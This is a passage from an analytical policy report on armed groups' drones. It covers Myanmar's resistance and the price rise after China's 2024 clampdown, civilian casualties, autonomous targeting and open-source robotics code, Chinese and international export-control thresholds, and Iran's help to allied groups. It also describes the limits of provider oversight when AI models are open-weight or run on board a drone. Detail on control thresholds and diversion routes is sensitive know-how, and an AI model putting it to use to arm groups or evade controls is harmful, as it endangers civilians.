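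ACLED attributes the higher price partly to inflation and the falling kyat, Myanmar's currency. But a weaker kyat should raise the price of an imported drone in kyat, not in dollars. Depreciation explains little of the rise from $3,000 to $6,250 if the expert converted at the market rate, but it could explain much of it if the expert used the official rate, which has been far out of line with the market. In either case, the price in kyat at least doubled, which was what mattered to a unit living on local donations. Some of the increase may also predate the clampdown, since Operation 1027 had disrupted trade across the Chinese border from late 2023.

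Arnold adds causes unrelated to drones. China pressed armed groups along its border to stop selling ammunition to the resistance. Once the three armies behind Operation 1027 had taken most of their home areas, they did not push far into central Myanmar, and one of them signed a ceasefire in January 2025. He also thinks the resistance grew complacent and repeated tactics that had worked in 2023.

These causes make each other worse, so their effects can't simply be added up. A group that could afford to replace seven drones lost to a jammer has reason to stop flying them once the price doubles. According to Su Mon Thant, a resistance group might be trying to get two drones in three months while the military orders a thousand at once.

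The squeeze is a poor natural experiment because everything happened to the same groups within about a year, and no comparison group faced jammers but not export controls. Comparing units supplied through Thailand with those supplied through China would come closer. The evidence supports only tentative conclusions, but the controls probably made drones scarcer and more expensive from late 2024, and jamming and the changing war probably account for most of the earlier fall. The rise in the military's strikes needs no such explanation, since the military was buying drones throughout.

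### Two years after the clampdown

The military was still carrying out far more drone strikes than the resistance in early 2026. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) counted 55 drone strike events between January 1 and February 25, 40 by the military and 12 by People's Defense Forces. These figures don't continue ACLED's series, because the two organizations count differently. The tally attributes no strikes to the large ethnic armies, although Mizzima's *Myitkyina airport targeted by FPV drones* reports that a coalition under one of them, the Kachin Independence Army, hit a radar station on February 8.

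The resistance has since found a way to avoid jamming. On September 10, 2026, an NUG unit sent six small drones into the Tada-U air base near Mandalay, aiming at hangars for Russian-made Yak-130 jets. According to DVB (2026), a Burmese news outlet, the pilots controlled them through fiber-optic cable, as the FLA does with some of its drones in Mali. The video cuts out as the drones reach protective nets, so the damage is unclear, but DVB thinks they almost certainly hit at least one aircraft. As recently as 2025, Arnold had found no shift to fiber-optic drones in Myanmar.

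Both sides now jam each other's drones. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reports that in September the Arakan Army, an ethnic army in the west, brought down military drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged base. Software that needs no link to a pilot would also get around jammers, but there is little sign of it in Myanmar. ACLED describes military drones that hover, identify targets and then attack, which could mean they are autonomous but could equally mean a pilot is watching a camera feed.

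Drones are evidently still getting through. Zachary Abuza, who studies the region's insurgencies at the National War College in Washington, told DW in 2025 that China had slowed the groups' purchases but "certainly didn't stop" them, and that buyers were looking beyond China. In July 2026 Thai police seized four FPV drones in the border town of Mae Sot, according to Burma News International's *Thai Authorities Seize Advanced Drones Intended for Smuggling into Myanmar*. The seizure is evidence of a smuggling route, but it doesn't show how many drones get through.

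### Harm to civilians

By May 2025 ACLED had recorded more than 570 drone strikes by the military. They killed at least 191 people, 158 of them civilians. These figures probably overstate the civilian share, because the count leaves out strikes in battles and Su Mon Thant's interviews suggest that many fighters' deaths go unreported. Even so, the military clearly attacks civilians on purpose. Myanmar Peace Monitor classed 26 of the military's 40 strikes in early 2026 as attacks on civilian targets, including hospitals, schools and camps for displaced people. One on February 15 killed a two-year-old and a woman in a village in Rakhine state.

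Resistance drones have also harmed civilians. On November 22, 2023, a resistance group was flying a drone with a bomb over Muse, a town on the Chinese border, when a military jammer cut its link. The drone crashed into the Zeyya Mingala Monastery, destroying it and injuring a novice monk. The group had not aimed at the monastery, and the military had a legitimate reason to jam an incoming bomb, but anyone who flies explosives over a town where the enemy has jammers can foresee that some will fall on houses. Su Mon Thant says such crashes have killed civilians and are one reason groups cut back on drones, which contributed to the fall in strikes.

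In February 2026 drones attacked the airport at Myitkyina, the capital of Kachin state, and one attack targeted a passenger aircraft, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor. The military blamed the Kachin Independence Army and local defense forces. Stratsea, an analysis site, called the attacks a marked escalation because rebels had generally avoided civilian targets. The military responded with drone strikes around the Kachin Independence Army's headquarters.

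ACLED had earlier counted 565 civilians killed by October 2025 in military drone strikes that deliberately targeted civilians. Su Mon Thant's total for all sides is much higher, but she does not divide the deaths by side. The difference might come from five more months of military strikes, resistance attacks, or a change in what ACLED included.

Drones remain a fairly small part of the danger from the air. ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026) describes groups of two to five jets repeatedly bombing a single target, which produces fewer recorded strikes but more deaths. The military has also begun bombing from paramotors, or motorized paragliders. The Guardian (2026) reports two paramotor incidents in 2024 and 353 in 2025. In late November 2026, a series of strikes on rebel-held areas killed 49 people and injured more than 90, according to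 Militarnyi's *Myanmar Military Strikes Rebel-Held Areas, Killing 49 and Injuring More Than 90* (2026).

### Controls that favor the stronger side

In mid-2024, a few months before the clampdown, the military bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China, the same kind the resistance had been using, and refitted them for combat. China's restrictions therefore affected who could have armed farm drones but did not remove them from the war. The military, which also has jets, kept its access. It has kept its other suppliers too. Russia held a joint exercise with the military in July 2026 that included practice against drones, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar-Russia joint military drills signal need for resistance forces to stay alert*.

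Arnold argues that China made this choice because it feared the military would collapse and China would lose its investments, including oil and gas pipelines to the coast. If he is right, the choice had little to do with protecting civilians. An exporter with different interests could have restricted supplies to the military instead.

There is a reasonable case for refusing drones to non-state groups, whatever their cause. Su Mon Thant puts the number of armed groups fighting the military at more than 3,300, and no exporter could vet them all. Some will lose their drones to worse people or become worse themselves, as happened to self-defense groups in Michoacán. A state at least has a chain of command and treaty obligations, so someone can be held responsible. That last argument is weak in Myanmar, where the state's own commanders order the bombing. The NUG bases its claim to govern on an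 election and counts as "non-state" mainly because it lost the capital to a coup.

Cutting off both sides would be fairer, but it would not make them equal. The 1991 UN arms embargo on Yugoslavia applied to everyone but mostly hurt the Bosnian government, because the Bosnian Serbs already had much of the old Yugoslav army's weaponry. A drone ban on both sides in Myanmar would likewise leave the military with its jets and paramotors. A rule denying dual-use drones to any force that systematically bombs civilians would at least have stopped the sale of farm drones to the military. It would need China's agreement, and China has so far done the opposite.

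Thailand now faces a similar decision. On November 29, 2026, Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup and became president in April, asked Thailand's prime minister to stop drones from crossing their border, which is more than 2,400 kilometres long. He said people were using the drones to undermine Myanmar's security and stability. If Thailand agrees, the resistance will struggle to replace the route through Thailand, while the military can still buy drones from China and Russia.

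## Open-source software and the spread of autonomous targeting

Border checks that can stop drones, like those Myanmar wants from Thailand, can't keep people from downloading software. Much of the software that flies small drones or recognizes objects in video is open-source, meaning that the code is published for others to use and change. As of late 2026, there seems to be no confirmed case of a non-state group using a drone that selects its own targets. But the components are cheap and widely available, and jamming gives armed groups a reason to try.

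### What armed groups are known to use

The best-documented recent case of a drone choosing its own target involves a state. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Citing a New York Times investigation, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone to the station but left the final approach to software, reportedly trained to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and missed its target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

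Ukrainian experts had already examined the wreckage of other Russian drones. They found small computers, no antennas for remote control, and unencrypted data listing the kinds of objects the software would attack. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but the American chipmaker Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. Confirming autonomous targeting by a militia or cartel would take similar evidence, and nobody seems to have published any.

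Some writers claim that such groups already use autonomous drones. Gamba (2025), in *Above the Battlefield*, states that Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Islamic State use AI-assisted drones in combat, but cites no recovered drone or specific attack. The Al Habtoor Research Centre calls the Houthis a leading example of the move to fully autonomous systems. Its evidence is a July 2024 attack on Tel Aviv by a drone that reportedly flew about 2,600 kilometres, but someone could have entered the destination before take-off. C-UAS Hub's *Global Drone Threat Report 2026* (2026), a summary of a report by the security company DroneSec, lists AI-assisted or autonomous targeting among the features that appeared in FPV drones in 2025, but does not identify who used them. A more cautious United Nations document on military AI notes that such systems attract non-state actors, but names only states as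 having tested or fielded them.

Products on sale are easier to document. Consumer camera drones have for years been able to follow a person or car selected on a screen. The Nvidia computer found in the Russian drones is a civilian part for robots that costs several hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia, but told the New York Times that resellers stock it widely and that it cannot track each one. A group could get these products, but their availability does not show that any group has used them. A drone that explodes leaves little to examine, so the lack of confirmed cases is fairly weak evidence that none has. Some group may well have used terminal guidance already. Routine use of drones that choose their own targets would be harder to hide and is much less likely.

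Armed groups also have reasons to wait. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because a failed experiment can expose the whole organization. Guns and a few types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian expect groups to rely on commercial and open-source tools, usually after states or companies have shown that they work. The war in Ukraine is now showing this publicly. Don Rassler, who studies terrorists' use of drones, said in ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) that African extremists need only go to YouTube or Instagram to learn from the war.

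### Why jamming makes on-board guidance attractive

Jammers work best at close range, and armies place them near whatever they want to protect. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose the link at the end of the flight, which is the part terminal guidance covers. Such guidance becomes more useful to an army's opponents as the army installs more jammers. It would have been useful to the small group in Sagaing that gave up flying after losing seven drones to jammers.

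So far, though, the best-documented way armed groups have countered jamming is to control drones through fiber-optic cable. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, claimed more than 70 explosive-drone attacks between March and mid-August 2026, and fiber-optic drones became its main weapon against Israeli troops, according to Crissy's *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (2026). Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026) describes these drones as cheap and hard to detect. Separatists in Mali and resistance units in Myanmar have used them too. Because a cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, its spread may have delayed the move to autonomy. But a cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly, and each drone needs a pilot. A group that is short of pilots, or wants to launch many drones at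 once, would still benefit from autonomous targeting software.

Jamming is a stronger reason to adopt terminal guidance than to adopt full autonomy. If the pilot can see a truck long enough to mark it, software that follows the truck is enough. Software that finds the truck by itself becomes useful when jamming or distance cuts the pilot's link to the drone before the truck comes into view.

### Following a target and choosing one

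To follow a target, software has to find the same object in each new video frame. It doesn't need to identify what kind of object it is. When tracking fails, the software usually loses the object or drifts onto something similar nearby.

Software chooses a target by searching a whole scene, comparing what it finds with the categories in its training data, and accepting a close enough match. A mistake can send the drone at something no person considered attacking. Even correct recognition may not be enough, because a program can identify a propane tank without checking whether people are standing next to it.

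A similar distinction matters under the laws of war. People who plan or decide on an attack must do what they feasibly can to verify that the target is military, and must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. A pilot who marks a truck can make both judgments about that truck seconds before the strike, but someone who sends a drone to look for trucks can make them only about a type of object, an area and a period of time. This may be enough in a desert where only one army drives, but it is much less likely to be enough in a town. American policy, which binds only the US military, classes a weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator as "semi-autonomous" and generally exempts it from the senior review that many autonomous weapons need.

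With some machines, a person chooses the place and software chooses the target. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the Zaporizhzhia drone fully autonomous, although people had picked the gas station. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map a person had drawn. Both drones still count as autonomous because software made the final choice. Restricting a drone to a set area can reduce the damage from a mistake, but only if the person who sets the area takes care, and the Russian operators sent their drone to a gas station in a city.

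### How open robotics code ends up in weapons

Few roboticists who publish their code intend it for weapons. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, a programme director at SIPRI, argue in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) that publishing it still makes armed machines easier to build, for states and everyone else.

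They argue mainly that a tested, well-documented program leaves a would-be user with much less engineering to do than a theoretical paper, which leaves nearly all of it. They expect this to become a bigger problem as researchers release general models that can run many kinds of robots with little adaptation.

Righetti and Boulanin give several examples of civilian software in military use. The Robot Operating System, a widely used toolkit for building robots, now has a military version. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, an open-source flight-control program, in drones that crash into their targets. Islamic State and other armed groups have used open-source software with commercial drones for almost a decade. The American and Chinese militaries have reportedly used Llama, a family of AI models from Meta. Righetti and Boulanin add that military use is not necessarily misuse, and Ukraine's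 use of Betaflight against an invasion illustrates this.

The examples are convincing evidence that open code ends up in weapons, but weaker evidence that it makes those weapons autonomous. Betaflight helps a drone fly, while a person typically still picks the target. None of the examples involves a non-state group using open software to choose whom or what to attack. Righetti and Boulanin also write that any motivated person or group could build a mobile weapon from open designs and off-the-shelf parts. This seems too strong, since by 2025 some resistance groups in Myanmar still couldn't buy batteries, despite years of experience and plenty of motivation.

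### Scoring the risk of a release

Righetti and Boulanin want roboticists to assess the risk of their work before they release it, and offer a simple matrix as one way to do so. The user scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the consequences from 1 to 3 each, then multiplies the two scores. According to the matrix's key, a result of 1 to 3 is low risk and needs basic measures at most. A result of 4 to 6 is medium risk and calls for measures to reduce it, while 6 to 9 is high risk and calls for reducing it drastically or avoiding it altogether.

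They compare open-source drone flight-control software with an open-source surgical robot. Someone could use either to hurt people, but they consider the drone software riskier because it is easier to misuse directly and because a machine that can travel can do harm on a larger scale. They don't score either one, so the scores below are the writer's own, with two possible severities for each.

| Work released | Likelihood | Severity | Result | Level in the key | Level in the grid |
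|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight-control software | 3 | 2 | 6 | Medium or high | High |
| Drone flight-control software | 3 | 3 | 9 | High | High |
| Surgical robot | 1 | 2 | 2 | Low | Low |
| Surgical robot | 1 | 3 | 3 | Low | Medium |

The drone software gets a 3 for likelihood because armies and armed groups already use such programs. Its severity is 2 for a single small drone and 3 for all the drones that might run the same code. The surgical robot gets a 1 for likelihood because an armed group would have little use for one. Its severity is 2 if judged by the number of victims and 3 if any death counts as severe.

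The drone software ranks first in every combination, as Righetti and Boulanin would expect. The matrix is less helpful for deciding what to do about the software. A score of 6 falls into two bands of the key, so a developer could either add some safeguards or cancel the release. A score of 3 is low in the key but medium in the grid.

More seriously, the matrix doesn't measure how much a release would add to what is already available. One more flight-control program would change little, because anyone can already download Betaflight. A finished program that finds vehicles from the air and steers a drone into them would probably change much more, yet both could score 6 or 9.

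### Closing research and the alternatives

Righetti and Boulanin oppose closing research unilaterally or indiscriminately because they think this would do great damage. Open publication lets other scientists check results and build on them, and lets people without a large laboratory enter the field. Closing research now would also not affect the copies people already have.

This is a strong argument against closing everything, but a weaker one against withholding particular programs. Righetti and Boulanin themselves describe openness as a matter of degree. Authors can leave out sensitive details, release work in stages, or give it only to users they have identified. Restricting a finished program for hunting vehicles would do little harm to science, because it has few civilian users. Restricting general object recognition would do more harm, because farms, warehouses and rescue teams can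 all use it. A skilled group could probably still assemble a targeting program from general tools, so until someone leaked a copy, restricting the finished program would mainly slow skilled groups and keep out less skilled ones.

Righetti and Boulanin propose a four-part roadmap. Universities would teach dual-use risks in their core robotics courses, and funders, journals and conferences would require or reward risk assessments. The field would screen publications and restrict access to the riskiest code, for example by asking users who they are and what they want it for, as gene-synthesis companies already do. Finally, roboticists would agree on which uses are unacceptable, building on steps such as the 2022 pledge by several robot makers not to arm general-purpose machines. They could also write these limits into software licenses.

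Teaching and risk assessment could change what researchers release in future, but they would affect armed groups only slowly. A militia can ignore a license, and Righetti and Boulanin concede that self-imposed red lines may not be enough to hold violators legally accountable. Restricted access is the measure most likely to stop an armed group, but it is also the most contentious, because a company or government could use it as an excuse to close off research. Righetti and Boulanin therefore want clear rules that the whole field has agreed on.

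They also propose that the field systematically document real cases of misuse. This could be one of the most useful ideas, because a public record of the software that investigators recover from drones would make it much easier to tell whether groups such as the Houthis have autonomous targeting or only long-range drones.

### When an AI company can cut off a user

In January 2025 OpenAI reportedly cut off a developer who had linked its AI model to a motorized rifle. Videos that spread online showed the rifle turning and firing in response to the developer's spoken commands. OpenAI said it had identified a violation of its ban on using its services to develop weapons, and had ordered the developer to stop before reporters asked about it. In the best-known video, a person ordered the rifle to fire and specified the directions, so the clip does not show an autonomous armed robot.

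OpenAI could act because the model ran on its servers. Every request went through the developer's account, so the company could inspect the requests and replies and close the account. It could not see the rifle directly, disable the motors, or stop the developer from connecting another model. OpenAI's monitoring might not have caught the project if the developer had never posted a video.

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) contrasts hosted models, which their developers can restrict or withdraw, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so its developer can't inspect requests or close the user's account. The developer can take down the original files but not the copies. On May 26, 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 models for generating text, according to CSIS. Most of these would be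 useless for aiming a drone, and many are probably variants of one another, but image-recognition models are just as easy to download.

Hosted models are also poorly suited to drones in a war zone, because a jammer could cut the connection to the company's servers. A group facing jammers would need software that runs on board, where no AI company can switch it off.

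## China's export controls and the limits of older arms agreements

Most small drones and drone parts are made in China. Export controls restrict which goods can leave a country and who can receive them, by requiring licenses or banning certain sales. China has controlled drone exports since 2015. It extended the controls to many parts and some smaller drones in 2023, lifted those on the smaller drones a year later, and revised the system again in October 2026. Whether a drone is controlled depends mainly on how long it can fly, how far it can go and how much it can spray. Most of the drones that villagers, militias and cartels use fall below these thresholds, and no threshold is based on whether a machine can choose its own target.

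### How an export control works

Officials start with China's *Dual-Use Items Export Control List*, which gives every item a code. Drones that can fly out of their operator's sight have the code 9A012, in which the 9 stands for aerospace, the A for equipment and the 0 for a link to conventional weapons. The list has only about 700 items, according to the commerce ministry's count in *CISTEC Journal* (2025), the magazine of a Japanese center that studies trade controls.

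Most entries set a threshold, such as a minimum flight time, and the exporter must apply for a license if a product reaches it. CISTEC's 2023 analysis of China's drone rules includes a translation of what applicants had to submit: the sales contract, a technical description or test report, proof of the end user and end use, and descriptions of the end user and importer. The end-user check is the step most likely to stop an armed group, but officials rely largely on papers the buyer supplied.

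Customs officers then compare the shipment with the paperwork. Since November 18, 2026, exporters whose goods come close to a threshold have had to declare the specifications and mark the shipment as uncontrolled. If officers doubt the declaration, they hold the goods while they ask questions.

A catch-all rule covers products that are not on the list, depending on what the exporter knows about the buyer. Under the version China introduced in 2023, a company may not export any drone, however small, if it knows or should know that someone will use it for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military purposes. CISTEC points out that the catch-all in China's general export law is narrower and leaves out ordinary military use. The difference matters for the groups in this report because Chinese officials might not regard a resistance unit in Myanmar as terrorists, but bombing an army base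 is plainly a military purpose.

Suppose a farm-supply dealer near the Myanmar border orders 50 drones for spraying orchards. The exporter has little reason to doubt the stated purpose and can ship them. The exporter would have to refuse if the dealer asked how well the drones could carry mortar shells, but the rule does very little when a buyer gives no such hint.

### China's thresholds since 2015

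The 2015 rules covered drones that could fly out of sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they could also take off and stay stable in strong gusts. They also covered drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more and drones with large spray tanks, which could spread chemical or biological agents.

China issued two further notices in July 2023, after months of reports that Russia was using Chinese drones in Ukraine. One covered parts, including powerful engines, infrared cameras, targeting lasers and long-range radios. The other imposed controls for up to two years on drones that the 2015 rules did not cover. It applied to drones that could fly out of the operator's sight for more than 30 minutes, weighed more than 7 kilograms at take-off or 4 kilograms empty, and had at least one suspicious feature, such as a device for dropping objects or the ability to carry uncertified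 payloads.

The threshold in China's temporary controls on consumer drones came closer than any other the country has set to covering the drones that cartels use in Guerrero, but its weight limits still left out ordinary camera drones. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adjusts UAV export controls* (2024) reports that China lifted these controls after a year, added precise motion sensors to the control list and kept the catch-all ban.

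The timing makes Myanmar weak evidence about export lists. China lifted those controls on September 1, 2024, two months before the clampdown on Myanmar's resistance began, and the unified list that took effect that December mostly rearranged existing entries. The supply restrictions that helped double the price of a farm drone therefore probably came from closed border crossings, pressure on traders and perhaps the catch-all rule. China could apply these measures to one side of a war, which it couldn't do with a threshold alone.

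*Announcement No. 49* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce and two other state bodies, changed the thresholds again on November 18, 2026.

| Feature | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time that requires a license in all cases | 1 hour or more | 3 hours or more |
| Shorter flight time, if the drone can handle gusts of 46.3 km/h | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes to 3 hours, with a simpler procedure |
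| Spray tank | 20 litres or more | More than 80 litres |
| Range | 300 km or more | 300 km or more |
| Power of a drone engine | More than 16 kW | More than 16 kW |
| Radio for a listed drone | Reaches beyond 50 km, or controls more than ten drones | Transmits at 1 watt or more, or controls more than ten drones |

The two flight-time rows apply only to drones that can fly out of the operator's sight. Under the simpler procedure, an exporter registers the details of each shipment and receives a certificate, but must still name the final user. A ministry spokesperson explained in a statement published the same day that some once-advanced drones had become mass consumer goods. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes the revision as tighter for riskier items and easier for common civilian ones.

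Most of the changes tightened China's export controls. New entries cover large motors, their speed controllers, long carbon-fiber propeller blades, and know-how for controlling swarms or navigating despite jamming. But the change to the rule on spray tanks loosened controls on farm drones, which both sides in Myanmar have used as bombers. Many large models carry around 40 litres and fly for well under half an hour, so they probably exceeded the old threshold but now fall below every threshold for complete drones.

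This makes the catch-all rule more important, but it is unclear whether the clause on military use survived the revision. The clause was a note to the entry for long-range and spraying drones in the earlier list. The October announcement gives that entry a new code and includes only the note exempting model aircraft. If the clause has lapsed, China's general law would still ban exports for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, but an exporter could knowingly sell an unlisted drone to a militia that China does not call terrorist. The ministry probably didn't intend this, since its spokesperson said China firmly opposes the use of drones for non-peaceful purposes, and it could clarify the rule with a brief statement.

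China also uses these rules as a tool of trade policy. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) reports that since August 5 China has strictly reviewed every listed drone item bound for the United States individually, with no simpler procedure. China gave non-proliferation as one reason, but armed groups don't get most of their drones from the United States, so the measure looks more like part of the two countries' trade dispute.

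### Why a camera drone escapes the missile regime

Governments wrote the two main international agreements in this field before consumers could buy quadcopters. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, aims to stop the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Neither is a treaty. Members of each agree on a common list of controlled items, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. China belongs to neither agreement, although CISTEC found that China's 2015 drone rules matched the thresholds of both.

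The missile regime's main threshold is the ability to carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of complete systems that meet it. Camera and farm drones fall far below this threshold. DJI's Mavic 3, a popular camera drone, weighs about 900 grams and can fly at most about 30 kilometres on one battery. A large farm drone can carry perhaps a tenth of the threshold payload for a few kilometres.

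The Missile Technology Control Regime has a lower tier for drones that can fly 300 kilometres with any payload and for drones that can spray more than 20 litres. Members have more freedom to approve these exports. Iran's long-range attack drones fall into this tier because they have the range for the stricter one but carry too little, only tens of kilograms.

The Wassenaar list comes much closer to covering consumer drones. It applies to drones that can fly for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can stay stable in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour, the same thresholds China used until November. DJI advertises up to 46 minutes of flight for the Mavic 3 and resistance to winds of 12 metres per second, or about 43 kilometres per hour. On those figures, the drone meets the 30-minute threshold but narrowly misses the one for wind. A DJI sales manager told the Financial Times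 in 2023 that China's new rules would not affect the company's ordinary products. FPV drones built to explode usually fly for less than 30 minutes, so they usually don't meet either threshold.

American and European lists use the same Wassenaar thresholds for small drones. In January 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, loosened the US controls on drones in the 30-to-60-minute group and let exporters send some drones to approved countries without an individual license. Previously, only Australia, Canada and Britain could receive drones in this group without one. The European Union also has a catch-all rule for military use, but it mainly covers destinations under an arms embargo, which include Myanmar but not Mexico.

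Governments could in principle lower the thresholds to cover every camera drone, but officials would then have to review sales of an ordinary consumer product, and armed groups account for a tiny share of its buyers. In *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) discusses two alternatives: classifying drones by what they can do instead of as civilian or military, and focusing on key weapons-related parts. It concedes that groups could get around the second by improvising. SIPRI judges that existing agreements cover only parts of the problem, and even that may overstate their coverage of small drones.

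### Robot dogs, humanoids and targeting software

No entry on China's list covers legged robots or humanoids as such. The one entry that mentions robots, 2B207, is coded as a nuclear non-proliferation control. The October announcement added know-how for controlling unmanned ground vehicles where communications are poor, but only if it meets five demanding conditions. For example, the machine must respond to ordinary language within a second and complete at least 95 percent of its tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. A robot dog could use this technology, but the entry does not cover the finished robot.

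The 2023 catch-all's ban on military use applies only to aircraft, so it does not fill this gap. If a Chinese company sold an unarmed robot dog to a militia, the sale would fall under the general law's narrower rules on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

American and European dual-use lists have similar gaps. Their robot entries cover machines made for explosive or highly radioactive surroundings, or for very high altitudes, so they leave out ordinary walking robots. If a company fitted a gun before export, the robot would fall under separate, much stricter lists of military goods, but a buyer can avoid those lists by importing an unarmed robot.

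Targeting software can also fall outside China's export controls. China's list exempts programs that are in the public domain or that shops sell without restriction, so the open-source code that Righetti and Boulanin worry about needs no license. A new entry covers software made specially for listed drones, but most FPV drones are not listed. Adding a program that finds trucks would make such a drone much more dangerous without bringing it closer to any threshold for flight time, range or engine power. Regulators could set a threshold for target recognition, but they would have to distinguish it from the functions that let a camera drone follow a cyclist.

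### Resale through third countries

Licensing officials can check the buyer named on a form, but they have little control over the next sale. Japan's trade ministry warns in a January 2026 presentation on drone exports that countries of concern route their purchases through several other countries. Small buyers may not need a smuggling network. DIIS notes that general shopping sites such as Amazon sell drones, which makes it almost impossible to control who acquires them.

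The best-documented figures are for Russia, although it is a state rather than a private group. In March 2023 The New York Times used Russian customs records to trace about $12 million worth of Chinese drones shipped to Russia since it invaded Ukraine. The drones came from 26 manufacturers and 70 exporters, and more than half were DJI products. The count included only direct shipments, so it missed any drones that passed through countries such as Kazakhstan or Belarus. DJI said it had never sold or marketed its products for use in war. That may well be true, but it doesn't stop distributors from later reselling the drones for that use.

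Investigators often know which drones a non-state group uses but not how the group got them. *From the Middle East to the Sahel* (Muresan, 2026) reports that JNIM mainly flies DJI's M30T, a professional model with a night camera, and cheaper Mavics that cost $500 to $700, but it does not trace how they reached West Africa. In Spain, authorities arrested three people linked to Hezbollah for acquiring essential drone parts, which shows that even a group backed by a powerful state buys some parts on ordinary markets.

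In its October announcement, China threatened penalties for illegal resale or diversion. Chinese officials can punish a company in Shenzhen, but they have much less power over a shop in another country, and most overseas retailers have no duty to ask customers how they plan to use what they buy. Checks within China are also difficult because the industry is so large. In 2023, a Shenzhen trade association counted about 15,000 Chinese drone companies.

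### How Iran taught its allies to build drones

Export controls rely on governments wanting to keep weapons from armed groups. Iran has spent two decades supplying such groups, despite Security Council measures against arming several of them. *Beyond the Axis* (2026), from the Century Foundation, an American think tank, reconstructs this process using more than 250 interviews and purpose-built databases of weapons seizures, training and sanctions. It describes a "capability ladder" in which Iran's Revolutionary Guards and Hezbollah court a group, train it, arm it and eventually teach it to build its own weapons from commercial parts.

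Hezbollah's drone program at first depended on Iran for both aircraft and repairs. In November 2004 the group flew an Iranian-made surveillance drone into Israel, the first known military use of a drone by a non-state group. Iran had given Hezbollah three of the drones. One crashed after that flight, and another broke down and needed an Iranian technician to repair it. A government could have halted the program for a while by stopping the three aircraft at customs or by stopping the technician.

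In 2004 the Houthis were a small Yemeni insurgency with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. By 2024 they had launched more than a thousand drones and missiles at ships and at Israel, and could repair their own drones. The Century Foundation argues that a few groups reach a point where their skills, contacts and access to parts form a production system that can survive losing a leader or a supply route. When the Assad government fell in Syria in December 2024 and Iran lost its land route to Lebanon, suppliers found other ways to deliver. The Houthis have since offered drone training to potential partners in Africa.

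Many of the designs are simple. The Ababil-T, for example, has a range of up to 200 kilometres, and a group can build it locally from commercial components. The Shahed-136, the long-range drone that Russia fires at Ukraine in large numbers, is harder to make. The Century Foundation finds no conclusive evidence that Hezbollah, the Houthis or Iraqi groups have used it, although the Houthis claim to have done so.

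It makes a stronger claim about engines, that states and armed groups can now buy "almost unlimited amounts" for the Shahed-136 directly from Chinese manufacturers. Such an engine produces roughly 37 kilowatts, more than twice China's threshold, so a company needs a license to export it as a drone engine. Changing the threshold would not solve this problem. Exporters may be describing the engines as light aircraft parts, or officials may be approving or overlooking the sales. WorldECR, a trade journal, reported in *China imposes new export controls on 'dual-use' parts* (2024) that China's revision that year followed months of American sanctions on Chinese companies accused of supplying drone parts to Iran. The Century Foundation adds that buyers set up new shell companies faster than Western agencies can identify the old ones.

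### What controls can still do

The Century Foundation concludes that this trade moves too quickly to police effectively, and that supply chains reroute almost automatically when a government blocks one path. That may be true of groups with a state sponsor, money and years of practice. Myanmar's resistance units had no help from Iran, and China's restrictions probably made drones scarcer for them. Guajes de Ayala would presumably be even easier to cut off. Controls therefore put more pressure on weak, isolated groups, which often have the best claim to self-defense, than on groups that a government supplies.

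Delay can be useful even when a group eventually gets what it wants. A militia that waits four months for motors launches fewer drone attacks in the meantime and may have to settle for worse parts. The effect is probably largest early, while a group still depends on outsiders for finished drones and repairs, as Hezbollah did in 2004. The Century Foundation recommends matching the response to a group's level of skill and working with other countries to make off-the-shelf parts harder to turn into weapons. It admits that holding groups back may have bad consequences, such as giving them political space or building up armed rivals that later escape control.

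The most durable benefit of export controls may be the records they create. The Century Foundation points out that a recovered drone can reveal who designed, built and supplied it, and a license application gives investigators a named buyer to start from. China's simpler procedure gives up most of the advance review but still creates a record, because the exporter has to register the same final user, quantity and product code that customs sees. The trail still ends if the next seller takes cash and writes nothing down, as one retailer of Islamic State's quadcopters did. Sales records will matter more if armed groups adopt autonomous drones, which have no pilot for police to find by following a radio signal or a cable. The record of a sale may then be the best remaining link to the person who launched the drone.

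## Limits that makers build into drones and satellite terminals

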